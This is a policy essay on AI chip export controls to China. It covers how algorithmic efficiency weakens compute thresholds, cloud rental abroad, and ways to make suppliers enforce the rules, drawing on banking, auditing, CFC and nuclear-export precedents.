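A company with opposite commercial interests supports Huang's claim about algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Developers get the same result from fewer operations, for instance by choosing better data or changing how the model works.

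This causes trouble for any rule with a fixed number in it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a task takes 10²⁶ operations today, then after t years it takes

10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ.

After two years that is about 2.8 × 10²⁴, which is below both the European Union's reporting threshold of 10²⁵ and the old American threshold of 10²⁶. The table also shows how long the training run would take on 760 H100s at 40% of their peak speed. A data centre can provide roughly that many H100s' worth of compute to Chinese companies before the November 2026 rule on remote access applies.

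| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10.4 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 21 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 months |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 18 days |

A limit that makes a training run impractical today could therefore be a minor inconvenience in two or three years. The limit would still weaken if efficiency improved only threefold a year, but the exact rate matters a great deal. At that rate, the run would still take about 14 months after two years of progress.

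Some important models already take that little compute to train. At the same speed per chip, 760 H100s could complete the 2.8 million chip-hours of training for DeepSeek's V3 in about five months.

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A government that relied on the American threshold would have received no report on most of these models, even if the developer and its cloud company were honest. Kaplan said that public estimates of the models' training compute had usually been too high, which would have misled officials who used them to decide which developers to watch.

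Governments can lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve. To keep up with sixfold annual gains, they would have to divide it by 36 every two years, and each reduction would cover more universities and small companies with nothing dangerous to report. They could instead base the rule on what a model can do, but then someone would have to test the model, because counting chips would not show whether the rule applied.

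Yet Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. A lab with more chips can try more ideas. Huang may be right that most progress comes from algorithms, but chips can still be important for finding those algorithms.

Efficiency gains also help whoever is ahead. If every developer needs a sixth as much compute as before for a given task, a company with seven times as many chips as its rival can still do seven times as much. Better algorithms therefore undermine restrictions meant to deny someone a particular ability much more easily than they close the gap between two competitors.

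*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from Chatham House, a British think tank that does not sell chips, reaches a harsher judgement. It argues that hardware controls are no longer adequate for AI because better algorithms and the spread of smaller models now matter so much. It cites DeepSeek, which released a strong and much cheaper model despite the controls. That example is less convincing than it looks, because DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had sold legally in China. DeepSeek's success with good American chips does not show what it could have done without them.

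The article accepts that export controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources, and recommends adding other measures, such as compute thresholds and checks on who uses leading models through the cloud. The thresholds would become less effective over time, as any other fixed number would. Checks on users would stay effective for longer, at least for models that the developer keeps on its own servers.

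### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, users need only enough compute to run the model, not to train it.

Chinese hardware is good enough for many of these models. The Ascend 950DT has up to 144 GB of memory and reads it at 4,000 GB/s. A model with 70 GB of parameters fits on one of these chips, which could read all of them 57 times a second, as fast as Nvidia's H20. The 950PR, which uses slower memory, could read them 23 times a second. That is slow for a commercial service but usable for one determined person.

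Once a model is published, chip restrictions therefore can't keep its abilities from anyone with modest resources. They can delay a Chinese lab from developing a model worth publishing, but they do nothing about models that American companies publish, including Nvidia's own. Chips still limit how many copies of a published model people can run at once. Either Patel's thousand hackers or his million could use a free model, but the million would need far more hardware.

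Further training complicates this a little, because a developer can start from a published model and teach it a new skill with a small fraction of the original compute. A rule that counts only the operations in the last stage would miss most of the compute used to produce the result.

### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies have also rented American chips that never entered China. This was mostly legal for a long time, though the November 2026 rule made some assertions about past arrangements that Morrison Foerster considers open to challenge. Tang and Tran call cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips. A supplier could therefore follow every rule and still provide the compute that the rules were meant to deny.

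We have no reliable total for how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, but one example suggests the scale. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary received roughly 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. If each was only as fast as an H100, their combined computing power equalled about 15% of that of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. Some of the GPUs may have gone to China, and those would not count as remote access.

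Nvidia's accounts allow another rough estimate. In the quarter to October 2026, customers based in China and Hong Kong spent about $8.6 billion with Nvidia on products other than the licensed Hopper chips. If 25% of that went on servers for data centres outside China, at $60,000 per GPU, it bought about 36,000 GPUs. Those would amount to 140,000 H100-equivalents if they matched the average chip Nvidia is making this year, compared with Huawei's average of 220,000 a quarter. The 25% assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the estimate leaves out chips that belong to foreign cloud companies with Chinese tenants. But rented compute could plausibly be as important to Chinese developers as Huawei's chips.

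The November rule should reduce this a good deal. It applies worldwide, and a seller can't avoid it by building the chips into a foreign product, because the usual exemption for goods with a small share of American parts doesn't apply. Still, a hundred separate sites just below its limit would together have the equivalent of 76,000 H100s, almost 9% of Huawei's production this year.

A customer could get around the rule by renting from several unconnected cloud companies, each of which would see a small, ordinary tenant. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran consulted thought that if a customer could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it. For the remote-access rule, that would mean a threshold of about 76 H100s.

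A company serving users can spread their requests over any number of sites, since each request is separate. A large training run is harder to split, because the connections between data centres are slow.

To detect split jobs, cloud companies would have to compare their customers' payment details, identities and patterns of use. Cooperative suppliers could do that, but they would have to collect information about many innocent researchers and businesses and share it with competitors or a government. Even if every supplier cooperated, how much privacy to give up for better detection would still be a political choice.

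The rule also can't easily restrict the use of chips inside the United States, because a chip in Texas that a Chinese company uses over the internet has never left the country. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close that gap. But Tang and Tran warn that if renting becomes harder, some demand will move to buying, either licensed H200s or smuggled chips.

### Denying, delaying and limiting use

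Tang and Tran complain that the US government has never made clear whether it wants to cap China's AI capabilities, slow their growth or shape how they develop. People who argue about whether chip restrictions "work" are often judging them by different goals, such as denying someone an ability altogether, delaying when they get it, or limiting how widely they can use it.

The evidence that chip restrictions can deny an adversary an AI capability is poor. China already has enough chips for one large training run if it concentrates them, efficiency gains keep reducing the compute such a run needs, and a single published model can make the restriction irrelevant. Denial might work briefly at the frontier, while only the largest clusters can produce a new ability. Chip restrictions can't support a policy that depends on an adversary never gaining that ability.

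Delay is much more realistic, and its length depends on two numbers. If the follower learns of new algorithms immediately and devotes the same share of its compute to the task as the leader did, then

delay in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth).

The compute gap is how many times more compute the leader has than the follower. Yearly growth is how many times more the follower can achieve each year. It is six times with better algorithms alone, and 15 times if the follower also gets 2.5 times as many chips.

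| Compute gap | Better algorithms only | Better algorithms and more chips |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1, the gap in chips delivered since 2022 | 13 months | 9 months |
| 26 to 1, Nvidia's 2026 output against Huawei's | 22 months | 14 months |

These estimates are illustrations, not forecasts. The delay would be longer if the leader kept its methods secret and shorter if the follower could learn from a published model. The estimated delays are also far shorter than the three to four years by which Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's, so a country that is years behind in hardware can be only about a year behind in AI. Both sides in the argument tend to cite the gap that supports their position.

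The value of a year's delay depends on how people use it. As Patel suggested, Anthropic's early partners could repair a lot of software in a few months. Other defences take longer. A hospital may not replace old equipment within a year, and governments have rarely agreed on new safety rules that quickly. Huang prefers talks with China about how both countries use AI. A delay doesn't rule out talks, and an agreement would be easier to reach before both sides had the ability in question.

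Limiting use is the aim with the best support for the next few years. Total use depends on the total supply of chips, which export controls affect most directly, and Huawei can't make up the difference soon. The publication of open models also undermines this aim less than it undermines denial. But limits on use will weaken too, as better algorithms reduce the computing needed to run models and China's memory factories grow. Huawei already compares somewhat better with Nvidia in running models than in arithmetic, because running models depends so much on memory speed. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the total memory bandwidth of the chips it produces will reach about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028, compared with 1% for arithmetic.

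The case for selling the H200 looks weakest here. BIS approved almost 580,000 Nvidia chips for China in six months. If Nvidia delivered them all as H200s, they would add about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei's total production in 2026. That is small compared with the US total, so the sales wouldn't end the American lead, but Chinese companies could serve far more users and run far more experiments than with domestic chips alone.

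## What would make enforcement pay for suppliers?

For now, chip restrictions are most effective at limiting how much AI China can run, so it matters whether suppliers stop large-scale diversion. They have little reason to look for it, because the law mostly punishes sellers for diversion they knew about. Governments could change that incentive in several ways.

| Remedy | How it changes the incentive | Who pays | Who could evade it |
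|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for foreseeable diversion | Not looking becomes expensive | Chip designers and server makers | Sellers with few assets or beyond the reach of US courts |
| Penalties scaled to sales | Large companies notice the fine | The supplier's shareholders | Front companies with few sales of their own |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Insiders gain by reporting | The violator, out of its fine | Small groups abroad who trust one another |
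| Market access for verified chips | Checking leads to more sales | The supplier, while the public bears the risk of mistakes | Buyers who pass the check and then move the chips |
| Outside audits | The sales side no longer judges its own customers | The supplier | Suppliers that choose a lenient auditor |
| Checks by foundries or clouds | The company that decides loses less by refusing | Foundries, clouds and their smaller customers | Designers with another foundry, and tenants who split their rentals |

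### Higher fines or better detection?

The reseller in the earlier example gained $150,000 by diverting a $300,000 server, so a $600,000 penalty deterred it only if its chance of having to pay it was above 25%. The next table shows the reseller's average profit per server at other penalties and chances of being caught.

| Penalty | 5% chance | 10% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $120,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
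| $1.5 million | $75,000 | $0 | −$225,000 |
| $3 million | $0 | −$150,000 | −$600,000 |

If investigators catch one diverted server in 20, the penalty has to be $3 million, or ten times the price of the server, to deter diversion. With the existing penalty, they could get the same deterrence by catching five times as many servers.

Raising the fine looks far cheaper because Congress can do it without hiring inspectors, but a reseller can't pay more than it owns. A $3 million fine costs a reseller with $400,000 only $400,000, so the chance of being caught has to reach 37.5% to deter it. Higher fines therefore have the most effect on server makers and chip designers, which have plenty of money but usually don't move the chips to China themselves.

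### Suppliers that never handle the diverted chip

A chip designer chooses how carefully to check its buyers, not whether a server is diverted, so a rule has to make careful checks cheaper for the designer than careless ones.

In the earlier example, a company selling ten servers spent $2,000 checking each buyer and found one who planned to divert a server. The checks and the lost sale together cost the company $50,000. During a shortage, the total would be only $22,000, because the company could check another buyer and sell the server to them instead.

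Now suppose the company pays $600,000 if investigators discover the diversion and prove that the company knew, and that they can prove this in one case out of ten. Under an alternative rule, the company would pay for any diversion that a proper check would have caught.

| The company pays if | Chance of discovery that makes checking worthwhile | The same, during a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators prove it knew | 83% | 37% |
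| A proper check would have caught the diversion | 8.3% | 3.7% |

The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. When it is hard to prove what a supplier knew, changing what the supplier is liable for can give it more reason to enforce the rules than a large increase in the fine would.

A good rule would protect suppliers that carry out a defined set of checks and promptly report what they find. BIS already reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Making suppliers pay for every diverted chip, however careful they had been, would be simpler, but the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen pointed out in 1994 that this kind of liability can discourage a company from investigating itself, because whatever it finds may be used against it.

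Gomes proposes penalties for suppliers that take part in diversion and liability for compute providers that don't check their customers properly. He notes that liability gives commercial companies an incentive but does little to deter people who aren't motivated by money. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member has called for the government to enforce a Biden-era rule on chipmakers' checks of their customers.

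A fine's effect also depends on the size of the company. A fine of twice the $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment would be about $1 billion, less than Nvidia takes in on an average day. A fine of 1% of Nvidia's annual sales would be about $4.6 billion at the current rate. The European Union's AI Act already sets fines this way, up to 7% of a company's worldwide sales for the worst violations. But 1% of sales may be trivial for a small reseller, so a law would need to impose the larger of a share of sales and a multiple of the illegal shipment's value.

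Suppliers may not believe threats of very severe punishment. In April 2018 BIS banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken an earlier settlement over illegal exports. ZTE soon stopped most of its operations. Trump intervened, and by July the government had lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine, another $400 million held in escrow and outside compliance monitors. The government would find it even harder to suspend Nvidia's exports, because American AI developers and the stock market depend on the company.

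### Banks and money laundering

Governments have made banks police their customers for decades. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 led to rules that require banks to keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. Since the 1990s, banks have also had to report transactions of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a crime is involved, and they can't tell the customer about the report. Under a rule that took effect in 2018, they had to find out who owned 25% or more of a company that opened an account.

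A bank can break these rules without knowing about any particular crime, because failing to run an adequate system is itself a violation. Chip exporters have no general duty to run such a system.

Fines for failing to prevent money laundering can be very large. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3.1 billion. US prosecutors said it had kept its compliance budget flat while its business grew, and had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years. Three money-laundering networks moved over $670 million through its accounts. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion in 2023, in a case that also covered sanctions violations. BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion in 2014, but its case was entirely about sanctions.

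Regulators also capped the size of TD's US retail business, a penalty between a fine and a ban. A cap restricts growth, which a growing company probably cares about most. BIS could similarly limit a supplier's sales through resellers in a region until the supplier had fixed its checks.

It is much less clear that all this has reduced money laundering, since nobody can measure the total. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) estimated that the policy affected less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times what it recovered. Both estimates rely on money that governments recovered, so they exclude any crime that the rules deterred.

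Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2019) found a clearer effect in Colombia, where bank deposits fell in areas with a lot of drug trafficking after the country tightened its anti-money-laundering rules in 2008. But the affected banks then lent less elsewhere, and small businesses that depended on them suffered. The drug money may also have moved into cash or property.

Heavy fines can also make banks' reports less useful. The economist Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that banks afraid of being punished for missing a crime will report almost anything, so investigators can no longer tell which reports matter. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal 2023, or more than 12,000 a day. BIS's small staff could read only a tiny fraction of that many.

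Chips should be easier to track than dollars, which are interchangeable. A server is a large physical object with a serial number, and a country may have only a few dozen places that could run thousands of them. But a bank sees its customer's transactions every day and can freeze the account, whereas Nvidia may never meet the final user and can't take back a chip it has sold.

Shell companies cause trouble in both cases. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and sent thousands of emails to businesses that set up companies. Almost half of those that replied didn't ask for proper identification. A chip supplier that checks only the name on an order could easily approve a company with an empty office.

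### Paying insiders

Smuggling schemes need people to order the servers, pack them, move the labels and deal with inspectors. If ten people know about a scheme and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. That is just above the reseller's 25% threshold, and reaching it requires no new inspections.

A 2025 Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects because of their information. On a $1 billion fine, the reward would be $100 million to $300 million. But if the smuggler is a shell company or has fled to China, BIS may collect nothing, and the whistleblower would get nothing. Rewards should therefore work best against large suppliers whose staff ignore warnings, since those companies can pay the fines.

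There is good evidence that money encourages people to report wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged corporate frauds in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, so the reward needn't explain the whole gap. Rewards would attract false tips, which would take up investigators' time.

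### Who chooses the auditor?

An outside auditor could check a supplier's sales records against the chips its customers can physically present. According to Newsroom America, the Chip Security Act would let companies track chips through facility inspections, their own statements or location signals. A company's own statement is the weakest of these, because the company making it wants the sale.

Hiring an auditor may not solve the problem if the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat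 some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013).

The same changes would be practical for chips. BIS could collect a fee from each supplier and assign the auditor itself. Repeat visits would be harder because a server, unlike a factory in Gujarat, can be moved before the second auditor arrives.

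Audits also depend on access to the buyer's facilities. Licences for H200 sales to China require the buyer to identify its users and prevent unauthorized remote access, but Tang and Tran consider these conditions very hard to check inside China. Even an honest auditor would need permission from Chinese authorities to enter the building.

### Do the White House Accord's audits cover chip sales?

Nvidia has already promised to hire an outside auditor, but not for its exports. On 29 September 2026, Jensen Huang signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) along with the leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which develops the xAI models.

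*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them. The controls cover the models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and whether a model breaks into other systems.

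These terms apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models", and none mentions chip customers, exports or diversion. Nvidia's auditor would therefore look at models such as Nemotron and would have no reason under the accord to ask how Nvidia had approved Megaspeed. AMD, TSMC, Amazon and Microsoft didn't sign the accord.

In December the companies agreed that each should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that January date.

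Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the labs' promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though her company sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain from stricter requirements.

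Still, Nvidia could use the accord's structure for exports. If the lawyers who stopped sales to Megaspeed had reported to an independent board committee, it would matter much less whether they had told Huang. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but so far those standards cover only models.

### DuPont's change of mind

A supplier may support a restriction if it can sell something else instead. The usual example is DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont opposed most limits for the next decade, though it promised to stop production if the evidence became convincing. It looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely gave up around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely.

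In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production, and in March 1988, after a major scientific review, DuPont said it would phase out CFCs completely.

Historians disagree about how much the substitutes influenced DuPont's support for a ban on CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont saw the ban as a commercial opportunity. CFCs had become a cheap, low-profit commodity, while the substitutes would sell for several times as much, and a company with DuPont's research budget could expect to lead the market. Without a ban, hardly anyone would have paid the higher price.

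Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight to the science and the threat of regulation. DuPont had no replacement ready for sale in 1986, and its competitors also knew about the main candidates. Users eventually eliminated most of their CFC use by reducing leaks or changing their methods, so the chemical companies' new products captured only a minority of the old market.

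The two accounts are compatible. Substitutes probably don't explain why DuPont began to expect regulation, but they made regulation less costly for the company. DuPont also wanted international rules because a purely American ban would have helped its foreign competitors. A chip designer would similarly prefer tracking rules that also bind its rivals.

Nvidia could profit from a chip with secure location checks, as chemical companies did from CFC substitutes, if access to more markets depended on those checks. BIS has offered a similar reward since 2007, letting approved foreign sites receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. But in 2025 it withdrew that status from Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese factories and moved them to annual approvals, so suppliers can't count on keeping such a reward.

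Unlike DuPont, Nvidia can't keep all its customers by selling them a substitute. A family buying a refrigerator doesn't care which gas is inside, so DuPont's substitute served the same buyers. Nvidia can't sell a verified chip to a Chinese AI developer that the United States wants to exclude, because the rule is meant to keep chips from that developer. CFCs were also a smaller share of DuPont's revenue, at about 2%, while Huang's estimate of the Chinese market equals about 11% of Nvidia's.

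Even with DuPont's support, a black market in smuggled CFCs grew in the 1990s, when old refrigerators and car air conditioners still needed them. Years later, scientists noticed an unexpected rise in one CFC in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China, but atmospheric measurements can't detect smuggled chips.

### Nuclear exporters

Nuclear reactor builders once competed partly by offering easier terms. In 1974 India tested a bomb with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 members.

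Under the nuclear export guidelines, an exporting company's government should obtain a promise of peaceful use from the buyer's government, physical security, and a right to approve any resale before the company can export a listed item. Since 1992, the buyer's country has generally had to accept international inspections of all its nuclear material. The guidelines aren't a treaty, but they make it harder for a customer to play suppliers off against each other, so a company that refuses a sale has less reason to fear that a competitor will take it.

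Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare a country's records with measurements of its nuclear material, using seals, cameras and samples. Governments fund the agency, so its inspectors don't depend on exporters for their income. The agency counts just 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity.

Nuclear export controls have made secret weapons programmes harder, but not impossible. Iraq bought much of what it needed from European companies in the 1980s, often as ordinary industrial equipment. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, using parts from workshops in several countries. Exporting countries also relaxed their rules for a large market. In 2008, after American pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement to accept inspections at all its nuclear facilities,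 and companies began to compete for its reactor contracts.

Gomes wants an international body for AI with functions similar to the IAEA's. Aarne and Petrie describe one that would keep a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. They expect national intelligence agencies to look for and report violations, as they do with nuclear weapons technology.

Chips would be much harder for such a body to control than reactors. A few companies sell a handful of reactors a year, mostly to governments or regulated utilities, and the buyer needs fuel and service for decades. Nvidia sells millions of chips a year to private companies. The United States and the Soviet Union also shared the goal of keeping nuclear weapons from other countries, and China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. American chip controls, however, target China, which has little reason to help enforce them and will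 eventually have its own chips to export.

### Moving the checks

A government could assign enforcement to companies that lose less by refusing customers, instead of trying to make refusal profitable for every company. TSMC is a good candidate while its advanced factories are full. It can turn away suspicious designers, but it can't tell who will use a chip that Nvidia designed. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking the factory machines that make security processors to one approved design until an international representative authorizes another. That would work better for a few standard parts than for a foundry with hundreds of customers.

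Cloud companies can do more about users than chip sellers can. Tang and Tran point out that cloud companies already measure each customer's usage for billing and, unlike a company that has sold a chip, can cut off access immediately. A hyperscaler can often use the freed capacity itself, but an indebted neocloud can't, so moving checks from Nvidia to neoclouds could make the incentives worse.

Members of the working group that Tang and Tran consulted discussed stricter checks for the newest systems and lighter ones for older chips. They thought this was "quite doable" for data centres abroad, because BIS can attach conditions to the export. Customers might move to foreign cloud companies that ask fewer questions, especially once those companies can buy good chips from non-American suppliers.

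### The cost to everyone else

Stronger penalties would lead suppliers to refuse some honest buyers. Suppose 10 buyers in 1,000 plan to divert chips, and a check catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags about 59 buyers, about 50 of them honest. A supplier that fears a huge fine and has other customers waiting will refuse them all rather than investigate. The number of relationships through which banks handle foreign payments for one another similarly fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, partly because of the cost and risk of compliance.

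During a chip shortage, a supplier loses few sales by turning away companies in countries such as Malaysia that look like possible fronts, so the refusals mostly hurt those companies. If chips became plentiful, the supplier would lose revenue too and have more reason to investigate buyers before refusing them.

It is harder to put a monetary value on privacy. Because cloud checks would also cover lawful users, Tang and Tran call for clear limits on what companies collect, how long they keep it and who can see it. Some members of their working group were less worried because ordinary research uses far less compute than training a leading model, so a well-chosen threshold might exempt most users from the checks.

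Checks also cost small companies relatively more. If an audit cost $500,000, it would add about 2% to the price of 760 H100s at $34,000 each. For a cloud company with 500,000 GPUs, even a $10 million audit would add less than 0.1%.

Liability could strengthen the largest companies in another way. The safest response for Nvidia would be to sell less through resellers and new neoclouds and more to Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which have compliance departments and known data centres. But these customers also have the most bargaining power and chips of their own. A strict rule might therefore hurt Nvidia most by making it more dependent on its largest buyers, an effect that fines and audit fees would not reflect.
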